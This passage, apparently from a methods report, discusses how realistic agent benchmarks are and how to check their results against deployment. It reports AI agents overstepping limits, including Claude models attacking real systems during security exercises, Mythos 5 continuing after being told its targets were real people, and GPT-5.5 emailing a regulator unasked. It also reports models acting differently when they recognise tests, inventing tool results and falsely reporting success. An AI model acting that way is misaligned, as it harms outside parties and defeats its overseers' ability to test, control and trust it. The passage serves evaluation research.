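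Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The separate measures are more useful than the index. In communication style, GPT-4o scored 31.5, against 87.4 for people. But when the researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. A simulator can evidently write very differently from a customer and still produce roughly the right success rates.

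In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks, but the average gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

The human side of the comparison has limits too. The participants were playing a role with no refund of their own at stake, all lived in one country, and talked to only one agent. The researchers also used a language model to screen the conversations and kept only those it rated as good role-play. This removes careless participants, but it may also remove some of the carelessness and impatience of real customers, so the true gap could be larger.

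Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons. They suggest having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same. This makes sense because the simulator's errors matter most when they affect one agent more than another.

### Shops and companies modelled on real ones

A team can reduce differences between the test environment and the real one by modelling the test on a real example. *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the e-commerce company Shopify, describes a system that explores a real online shop and writes an anonymous specification of its menus, filters, page types and price range. Other agents then build a working shop from the specification for about $60.

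The researchers compared seven real online shops with three test shops filled with invented products. The pages were about equally complex, with an average of 1,724 clickable elements in the real shops and 1,494 in the test shops. But the real shops had 314 ways to move between pages and menus, while the test shops had only 188, mainly because they left out external links and marketing pages. An agent therefore has fewer chances to get lost in the test shops.

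To compare agents' behaviour, Savadikar and colleagues built three "twin" shops, which copy particular real shops and use their actual product data. GPT-5 completed 72.7% of the tasks in the real shops and 72.4% in the twins. This near-perfect match hides differences that cancel out:

| Task | Real shops | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| Filtering products | 66.7% | 75.8% |
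| Long tasks with several steps | 60.4% | 55.6% |
| All tasks | 72.7% | 72.4% |

The outcome also differed in 26.8% of the matched runs. Some of these differences are probably chance, since an agent can succeed and then fail in the same shop, so the figure needs to be compared with how often outcomes differ between repeated runs in the real shops. The close match in overall success applies only to the twins, so it doesn't show that agents behave the same way in shops with invented products, which a fully synthetic benchmark would use.

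Kłeczek and colleagues had no real company to copy for their benchmark of fictional businesses, so they asked experts in each industry to check that the questions and data structure resembled those of real companies. An expert then saw pairs of documents or customer reviews, one generated and one written by a person, in random order, and tried to pick out the generated one. The team revised its generator until the experts seemed to do little better than chance.

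The blind comparison is a good way to find artificial wording, but it tests one document at a time. Kłeczek and colleagues did not ask the experts whether the proportions were realistic, because a good system should solve the task whatever the proportions are. In their invented support department, 16% of the tickets point to the wrong document. An expert could find every ticket convincing without knowing whether the true share in such departments is 2% or 40%. Not knowing the true share is acceptable when testing whether an agent can detect wrong references, but estimating how much time the agent would save a real department requires it.

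### Why plausible does not mean representative

Many authors ask people to rate how realistic their test items are. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Petrova and Burden built 904 conversations that test properties such as honesty under pressure. They had 100 participants rate 100 of these conversations on a scale from 1 to 5, with five people rating each. They report the average, 4.10, as overall realism.

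That average covers five questions, three of which have little to do with realism: whether the user's intention is clear (4.35), whether the situation is important for AI to handle well (4.23) and whether the scenario tests what it claims to test (4.17). The two questions about realism scored lowest. Naturalness, or whether the exchange feels real, averaged 3.91, and plausibility, or how likely the situation is in real use, averaged 3.86. Petrova and Burden explain that some scenarios are deliberate attacks on the model, which ordinary users rarely attempt. That is a good reason to accept a low score, and it shows that a test item can be useful without being typical.

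A benchmark can be unrepresentative even if raters find every item realistic. Raters might agree that all 120 permission items could happen in an office, since managers do withdraw permission and deadlines do pass. But half the items involve dates, a much larger share than in the imaginary office described earlier, so the benchmark overstated the plain agent's failure rate in that office. Raters who judge items one at a time can't detect this imbalance or object to situations the benchmark leaves out. To check the mix of items, the team has to compare it with a sample of real requests.

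### Models that recognise a test

Human raters also can't show whether an item looks real to a model. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. The test would then understate how often the model misbehaves in real use.

Researchers measure how often models suspect they are being tested in two ways. They count how often a model mentions a test unprompted, which probably gives too low a figure because it misses any suspicion the model doesn't state. They also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. This probably gives too high a figure, because the model may be able to recognize a test when asked but not use that ability while working.

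The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used deployment records to find out what reveals that a test is not real use. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues collected records of the institute's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised the tasks in those records and gave them to a model in a simulation, where another model played the user and made up the result of each tool call. They then used the same simulation for the actual test, which gave the model opportunities to sabotage safety research.

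The records and the repeated tasks involve the same work, so a model that can tell them apart must be using cues from the environment, such as an implausible file listing. The repeated tasks and the sabotage test share a simulated environment, so any difference between them comes from the task.

Three Claude models were shown pairs of transcripts with similar everyday tasks and asked to pick the simulated one. The best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All three identified the sabotage test much more easily, often because the stakes were so high. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing to these models, and most of the remaining suspicion came from the task, so more realistic tool results would not remove it. But Souly and colleagues point out that such suspicion does not necessarily invalidate a test, because a model given the same task in real use would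 be suspicious there too.

The records came from one institute's programming work, so they don't show what a convincing hospital or law office would look like. The result may also not hold for newer models. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, repeated the comparison with 50 real coding sessions and newer models. They measured how often a model judged the simulated transcript more realistic than the real one. A model that couldn't tell them apart would do so about half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the rate stayed below 20% even with the better of their two methods for raising realism. The studies used different data and questions, but newer models are probably also better at spotting simulations, so testers need to measure this again for each model.

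The first method is critique refinement. Before each step of the simulation, a copy of the tested model criticises the planned message or tool result, the simulator revises it, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The second method runs the tested model inside a real coding harness, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the model judged the test more realistic than a real transcript.

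| Tested model | Critique refinement, all tests | Real harness, coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Critique refinement helped with every model, but each could still usually pick out the test. The gains from the real harness were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the coding tests, combining critique refinement with the real harness worked best for every model and brought GPT-5.5 to 9%.

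Critique refinement also made the tests drift from their purpose. With GPT-5.5, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the test followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced this to GPT-5.5's criticism, which took the test's purpose into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The gains in realism persisted in the tests that kept to their purpose, so drift doesn't account for them. The method also gives a model some influence over its own test, although the researchers saw no sign that any model exploited this.

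### When a model says that nothing is real

A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse, because it may conclude that nobody can get hurt. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the setting was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic initially attributed the attacks to the models mistaking real targets for part of the exercise.

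By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and revised this explanation. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Copies of the model shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs of reality, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The task seems to have biased its reasoning towards a conclusion that let it continue. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

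AISI had a similar incident with Mythos 5, although the testers had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The model described real people as simulated and tried to attack them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident safely in a simulation and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, such as that the person was real. When asked directly, the model then usually said that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run.

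A stated belief is therefore weak evidence of why a model acted as it did. Still, the belief does seem to matter. Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence left no doubt, and a third model in Anthropic's incidents stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real. However, this third model usually continued when researchers reran the episode. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so their rate of harmful actions might overstate how often they would act harmfully in a real system.

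A model can thus misbehave more often in a test than in real use if it believes the setting is simulated, and less often if it suspects a test. Both problems appear in 100 simulated security exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran on eight models. Mythos 5 attempted an attack outside the permitted scope in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in only 0.3%. But the newer Claude models suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, and in 89% it stated, correctly, that the results of its tool calls were fabricated. It might attempt fewer attacks in a real exercise.

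Discarding every run in which a model calls its surroundings fake would still be a mistake. Models have said this about real people, and OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal coding traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in these runs as important evidence. Testers can report these runs separately, but that doesn't show what the belief causes, because models may voice it mainly when they are already inclined to continue. A better test is to vary what the model is told. The permission team could write one version of an item that says the drive is a practice copy and another that doesn't mention it. The manager has withdrawn permission in both, so any increase in deletions in the first version would be caused by telling the model that the drive is a copy.

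### Is more realism always better?

Removing as many differences from real use as possible is roughly right for claims about how often a model misbehaves, but wrong as a general rule. It suits those claims because a model that recognises a test may hide the behaviour in question.

Making tests realistic is expensive, and the same money may produce more useful evidence if spent elsewhere. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared critique refinement with longer tests that cost about as much and tried several approaches to each situation. The longer tests looked less realistic, but the worst behaviour in them was more concerning. A developer who wants to know whether a failure can occur at all might reasonably choose the longer tests.

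Making a test more realistic may also change what it measures. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5's most concerning behaviour was taking drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to ignore it and had nobody to turn to. The realistic versions never combined these conditions, and the behaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the behaviour would be rare in ordinary use, but the realistic tests can't show what the model would do if those conditions arose.

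A live internet connection is the most realistic way to give an agent internet access during a test, but in the incidents of 2026 it let agents harm people who had nothing to do with the test. Tests of dangerous behaviour therefore have to use an artificial environment, which leaves some uncertainty about whether agents would behave the same way in real use.

Added realism is most useful in the features that the mechanism depends on. For the permission module, these are the size of the mailbox and the wording of the withdrawals. Lifelike company logos and small talk are lower priorities.

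## Checking benchmark results against deployment

Even with a realistic mailbox, the permission team would learn only how often an agent fails once permission has lapsed. To estimate how many wrongful deletions to expect, a company would also need to know how often permission lapses in its own offices and whether agents fail as often there as in the test.

### From a test result to a rate in real use

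An agent's failure rate in deployment is a sum over the situations it meets. If situation *s* makes up a share *p*ₛ of all tasks, and the agent fails in a share *f*ₛ of those, then

failure rate = Σₛ *p*ₛ × *f*ₛ.

In the invented example, the rival agent deleted the folder in 40% of the items in which the manager withdrew permission by message. Suppose managers withdraw permission this way in one of every 2,000 office tasks. If the agent fails as often in the office as in the benchmark, it will wrongly delete a folder in 1/2,000 × 40% = 0.02% of tasks, or 20 per 100,000. But if real managers are clearer and the agent fails in only 10% of these cases, there will be 5 wrongful deletions per 100,000 tasks.

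If the team knew only that withdrawals occur in between one in 5,000 and one in 500 tasks, and that the agent fails in 10% to 40% of them, the rate of these failures could be anywhere from 2 to 80 per 100,000 tasks. Writing more benchmark items would not narrow this range much, but searching old records might. If the team found ten withdrawals in the records of 20,000 tasks, the 95% interval for their frequency would run from about one in 4,200 to one in 1,100. The search would miss any withdrawals that the team didn't recognise.

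The frequency of withdrawals can also affect whether the module is worth using. The module cut the plain agent's wrongful deletions after a withdrawal message from 20% to 5%, which would prevent 7.5 wrongful deletions in 100,000 tasks with 50 withdrawals. If the same tasks include 4,950 deletions that the manager still wants and the module blocks 2% of them, it would block 99 wanted deletions, about 13 for every wrongful one it prevents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much more harm a lost folder does than a blocked deletion.

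*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) reports defects in 41.79% of 10,000 test turns set in healthcare and finance. It warns that this is not an expected failure rate in production, because the test deliberately sets traps for the agent. If real users met such a trap in one turn out of 1,000, the same defect rate would produce about 42 defects per 100,000 turns. An agent that also failed in 0.5% of ordinary turns would produce about 500 more, so most of its failures would come from situations that the test left out.

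### Replaying real conversations before a release

Developers with records of real use can take the frequencies from those records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way of doing this at OpenAI. They drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. The method works as follows:

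1. Pick user messages at random from conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the instructions for a grading model, count each kind of misbehaviour and use its share of the replies as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare.

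The researchers tracked 20 categories of forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and deceptive or otherwise unwanted conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool. They mainly tested their forecasts on the release of GPT-5.4, using forecasts based mostly on conversations with GPT-5.2. They also reconstructed forecasts for earlier releases in the GPT-5 series.

They registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

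### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's usual test on "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that the previous model's rates would stay the same.

The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting whether rates would rise or fall. Across three releases, the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because neither model had failed on any prompt about extremism. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Only four of the 13 large changes were for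 GPT-5.4, so most of this evidence comes from reconstructed forecasts.

The forecasts were also often roughly the right size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences.

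That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently a hundred times as common as others from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat the old rates across all 20 categories, but they found no support for this (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 categories and worse in nine.

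A few categories show how varied the results were.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for invented tool results was very accurate, and a developer who relied on the old rate would have missed a threefold increase. The simulation did worse on calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It underestimated the rate by a factor of 21, while the old rate was too low by a factor of only about three.

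Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are the changes a developer most needs to know about. But the old rates are necessarily wrong by at least that factor in these categories, because the categories were selected for how much they changed. Nobody can identify them before the release, so a developer who has to decide in advance must work with all the forecasts, good and bad.

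The comparison with the challenging prompts is somewhat better supported. The simulation's rates were closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the researchers do not count this as a confirmed prediction, because they corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a copying error that had made the old rates look worse than they were. Both corrections weakened their case, and they published the results from each stage. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, had no statistically significant advantage over either method.

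### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model is used. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 also replay its own conversations. Those conversations contain the messages users actually sent GPT-5.4, so any remaining difference from its real rate comes from the simulated environment. Comparing these replays with GPT-5.4's replays of GPT-5.2's conversations isolates the effect of the messages.

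The two errors can partly cancel out. Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in deployment, a replay of the model's own conversations gives 20, and a replay of the older model's conversations gives 30. The environment halves the rate and the older model's messages raise it by half, so the forecast of 30 is only 25% too low. The next forecast could be much worse if both errors were in the same direction.

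For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated the replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it. If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but checking this will require another release.

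The mix of messages also matters. In many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed its standing instructions during those weeks. A company that uses last year's records to estimate how often permission lapses could therefore be wrong even if it never changes its agent.

These results cover ordinary ChatGPT use by people who let OpenAI use their data. They exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files and the coding agent Codex. They also cover only single replies, whereas the permission team's agent may take many steps before it deletes anything.

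### What the model and the grader could see

Replayed conversations look much less like tests than invented ones do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For the traditional tests, including coding tasks and mathematics problems, the figure was at least 98.9%. GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, so the comparison doesn't show whether a new model would notice that an older one had written the earlier replies.

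A more serious limitation is that the same grading model produced both the forecast and the outcome. This makes the two comparable but hides shared errors. If the grader misses half of all invented tool results, it will halve both rates, and they can still match. The study therefore tests whether the simulation predicts the grader's labels. Whether those labels show how often users were misled depends on the grader's accuracy, which people can check by reading a random sample of real replies. To detect deception, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

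### Forecasts for agents that use tools

Testing a new model on past agent conversations is difficult because an agent's next step often depends on files and websites that have since changed, and the new model can't be allowed to delete real files. In a test using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool results. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that day, a store of earlier tool results and read-only versions of online services. A judge model then tried to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

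When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work in this way, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real records. For its successor, GPT-5.5, the paper gives a forecast but no later measurement to compare it with.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, used the method before a launch decision. It estimated that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in coding work, nearly always in minor ways. Some of the increases were in how often the model ignored the user's limits on what it could change, a problem close to the one the permission team is studying. OpenAI calls the pipeline "still experimental" and acknowledges that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

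### Public chats instead of private records

Most researchers can't get a company's records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute called WildChat, a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that participants had agreed to make public. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

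The forecasts were rough but informative. They correlated with the real rates at 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main study, which used three of these models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. External researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned conduct grew only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

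WildChat was much less useful for agents. In the six categories closest to agent work, such as claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so there were few chances for the mistakes an agent makes halfway through a long job. The permission team would need public records of office agents at work.

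Sheahan and Carroll also found unexpected support for a synthetic test. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates whole conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The WildChat and Petri results ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

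This supports Petri's ranking of models, but it doesn't show how often the models misbehave in use, or that Petri measures serious misbehaviour in particular. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly measure general quality, such as how well a model handles uncertainty. They also concede that an OpenAI judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

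### Tasks from other people's work

A team without deployment records can still test its conclusion on tasks it did not invent. *AlphaEval* (2026) takes its tasks from companies that use agents in their core business. It also surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products, and 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a model update improved their product. Even if companies gave the permission team tasks, many would therefore have trouble providing a reliable measure of success.

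Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a benchmark built from 65 changes that the data company's engineers had made to its software. The company built it because public benchmarks looked nothing like its 17 million lines of code, mostly in Java and C++. Agents passed 80% of their attempts at Java-only changes and 55% of their attempts at changes that spanned both languages, a difference that a benchmark of small single-language projects could not have shown.

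A sample of real tasks can still be unrepresentative. Snowflake started with thousands of changes and kept those that had enough tests, ran reliably and passed several reviews, so work that is hard to check automatically is probably under-represented. Snowflake also influenced which tasks were included in the benchmark, which it used to develop and compare its own coding agent.

The permission team can best use tasks from other sources to try to refute the claim that the module helps with withdrawn permission in general. If the module makes no difference to 50 real requests in which permission had lapsed, that claim is false, however well the module did on the team's own items.

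### Would an expert accept the work?

A run can also pass the verifier but be useless to the person who requested the work. In software projects, maintainers make this judgment when they review proposed changes before adding them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR in which models with high scores on earlier coding benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers would not accept.

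Reviews of this kind need a baseline, because maintainers also disagree with one another. The simplest way to get one is to mix in human-written changes that the project accepted in the past, without telling reviewers which are which. If reviewers accept 45% of the agent's changes and 75% of the human ones (invented numbers), the agent's acceptance rate is 60% of the human rate. A rejected change is also not necessarily a failure, because a human contributor would usually receive comments and try again, while an agent in a benchmark often gets a single attempt.

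FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to capture the maintainers' judgement in advance. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task, writing down what would make them reject a change. One task requires the agent to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the change failed because it would break if someone later changed where the function sends text.

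However, tests and language models apply the maintainers' written criteria to new solutions, without the maintainers reviewing each one. A high score therefore predicts acceptance only if the criteria are complete and the grading is accurate. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having maintainers write deliberately bad solutions that might pass and good ones that might fail. A blind review of some passing solutions would test the prediction directly.

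Whether a project accepted a change is an imperfect standard too. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that in 80% of tasks in the benchmark's second version, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted. Closer review often found cases that the adopted change had missed, including one security flaw. The new version also has harder tasks and more requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, compared with 54.6% on the previous version, and SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models listed. Which agent does better therefore depends partly on the tasks and on how strict the reviewers are.

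The permission team could show managers the final state of the drive and ask whether they would accept it. A manager might reject a run that passes the folder check, for example because the agent kept the folder but told the whole department that the project was in legal trouble.

### Incident replays and shadow runs

In an incident replay, researchers reconstruct the situation just before a real failure and let the agent continue from there. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did this after Claude models attacked real systems. The permission team could ask the engineering firm for cases in which someone deleted a folder after losing permission. If the module misses two of three such cases because the manager had moved to another department, the team can no longer say that its list covers the lapses that matter at that firm.

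Replaying incidents can't give a failure rate, because the collection includes only problems that somebody noticed. The incidents should also date from after the freeze, because the team may have designed the module to stop earlier ones, and stopping those in a replay would prove little.

A shadow run covers ordinary work as well. The agent receives real requests as they arrive. Software records its proposed actions without carrying them out, while an employee does the job as usual. The permission team could run its module this way for three months, count how often permission lapses and ask managers whether they still wanted each deletion the module would have blocked. These measurements would replace the invented frequency and the invented 2% in the earlier calculation.

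Shadow runs become less accurate as tasks get longer. Once the agent proposes something the employee didn't do, the real drive no longer shows what would have happened next, and the team has to simulate the rest. OpenAI's replays of coding work have the same problem. Shadow runs also leave out how people would react to the agent. A manager who knew that an agent was about to act might write more clearly, or stop checking.

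| Evidence | Claim that it can refute | Question that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks written by others | The module helps beyond the team's own items | How often do such tasks occur? |
| Expert review of finished work | A run that passes is good enough to use | Are the experts' standards right? |
| Incident replay | The module would have stopped known failures | How common are these failures, and which ones did nobody notice? |
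| Shadow run | Lapses are as common, or needless blocks as rare, as the team assumed | What happens once the agent really acts? |
| Forecast checked after release | The predicted rate is about right | Did the grader miss the same cases both times? |

### Failures too rare or too severe to wait for

A developer may object that some failures are too harmful to wait for deployment data. If an agent might destroy the only copy of a contract, seeing it happen in deployment is too late to prevent the loss. Replaying old conversations doesn't solve this problem, because it can miss rare failures. OpenAI says that its replay method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and that deliberate attempts to provoke failures remain necessary. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

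A benchmark that finds no failures can also miss behaviour that would occur many times in deployment. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies. Finding no failures in 100,000 replies therefore rules out only rates above roughly 0.003%, so there could still be 3,000 failures in 100 million replies.

The objection is right that developers should act on probes in such cases, but they often don't need a precise rate to do so. Suppose the engineering firm permanently deletes 5,000 folders a year, having a person confirm each deletion costs $1, and losing a vital contract would cost $500,000. Confirmation then costs $5,000 a year, so if it reliably prevents the loss, it is worth the money as long as the risk exceeds 1% a year. If the agent ignores clear withdrawals in a probe, the firm might well conclude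 that the risk is above 1%, even without knowing whether it is 2% or 20%.

A reassuring result deserves more caution. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research saw little misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra but did not treat this as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it so often recognised the tests. An agent's good behaviour in a test therefore can't justify removing the person who confirms deletions.

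Developers can also take a middle course between probes and plain replays by oversampling the risky part of real use and then correcting for it, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. Suppose that 1% of an office agent's tasks involve permanent deletion. The developer replays 50,000 deletion tasks and 50,000 others, and finds failure rates of 2% and 0.01% (again invented). The overall rate is 1% × 2% + 99% × 0.01% = 0.03%. A random sample of 100,000 tasks would have contained only about 1,000 permanent deletions. The correction requires knowing what share of real tasks each group represents, which the permission team doesn't know for any of its 12 families.

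## Writing the construction audit

Most teams will publish a benchmark before they have any deployment evidence, so readers have to judge it largely by how the team built it. Papers often include little information about this. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scores well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations, in five areas such as model settings, cost and types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the four on older benchmarks without agents. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the figures are rough. None of the five areas covers who wrote the tasks or what the writers knew about the results.

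A construction audit is a short report, published with the benchmark, on who made the items and the verifier, what sources they used, what they knew about results at the time, and what later checks found.

### The form

Authors and sources have separate fields because many authors can work from a single blueprint. The last column gives the assumption a reviewer should make if a field is empty.

| Field | What a reviewer can infer | If the answer is missing |
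|---|---|---|
| **Intended claim**, with the agents and conditions it covers | Which kind of evidence the authors need | The claim covers only the tested agents and items |
| **Authors** of the method, blueprint, items, answers and verifier | Where one person's misreading could affect both the method and the test | One team wrote everything |
| **Shared sources and models** behind any of these parts | Whether different authors worked independently | All the authors used one blueprint |
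| **Knowledge of results** at each change | Whether selection could have produced part of the result | The authors had seen the scores |
| **Items proposed, revised and dropped**, with reasons | How much selection could matter, and whether one rule applied to all items | The published items may be the favourable ones |
| **Freeze**: its date, what it covered and where the authors recorded it | Which results came from a fixed test | All results come from development |
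| **Verifier checks**, with false passes and false fails for each agent | Whether scoring errors could explain the difference between agents | Small differences mean little |
| **Number of families**, with items and runs in each | How precise the result is | Margins of error based on items or runs are too narrow |
| **Outside evidence** from other people's tasks or from real use | Whether the result extends beyond the authors' items | Nobody has checked |
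| **Claims not supported** | Whether the abstract and conclusion go too far | The reviewer has to work out the limits from the other fields |

An empty field is not evidence of misconduct, but authors can make the form easier to read by entering "none", "not recorded" or "withheld". A reviewer could check "none dropped" against the log, whereas "not recorded" means that no check is possible.

Even an incomplete answer can be useful, because a reviewer who knows only how many items were dropped can calculate how much dropping them could have changed the result. Suppose the permission team dropped 15 of its 120 items after seeing results and kept no record of how the agents did on them. On the 105 remaining items, with one run each, the agent with the module leads the plain agent by 40 percentage points, or 42 items (again invented). In the worst case, the plain agent succeeded on all 15 dropped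 items and the agent with the module failed on all of them. The agent with the module would still lead by 27 items out of 120, or 22.5 points. A lead of 10 points on the remaining items could have come entirely from the selection, because it amounts to fewer than 15 items.

### A study of agent design patterns

A design pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem in software. In *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns*, Huang, Ru and colleagues (2026) test patterns meant to stop agents from reporting success when something has gone wrong. They started from accounts of failures at two companies. At one, a map server reported success but returned an error message instead of a map. A third contributor supplied a design for agents that share files.

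The researchers built three small systems that imitate these problems. One updates business records, one passes files to two recipients and one publishes maps. Each system can run with two kinds of safeguard, separately or together. "Contracts" check the information, for example whether a record is the intended one or a map image is blank. "Execution controls" govern the order of steps, retries and recovery after a crash. A program generates the agent's proposed actions, some deliberately wrong, and no language model takes part, so the experiment tests only the software around an agent.

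Each system faced 12 scenario families. The table first shows how many the system handled correctly, either by completing the task or by refusing or stopping when it should. It then shows how many the system falsely reported as complete.

| System | No safeguards | Contracts only | Controls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business records | 2 / 8 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 4 | 11 / 1 |
| Shared files | 2 / 5 | 6 / 2 | 7 / 5 | 11 / 1 |
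| Maps | 1 / 8 | 4 / 1 | 2 / 10 | 11 / 1 |

With all the safeguards, the map system handled 33 of the 36 families, compared with 5 without them. Adding only the controls made false reports more common. Retrying got past a publishing failure in two more families, but the system then reported success without checking the map, which was faulty.

The audit form for this study would look like this:

| Field | Answer for Huang and colleagues |
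|---|---|
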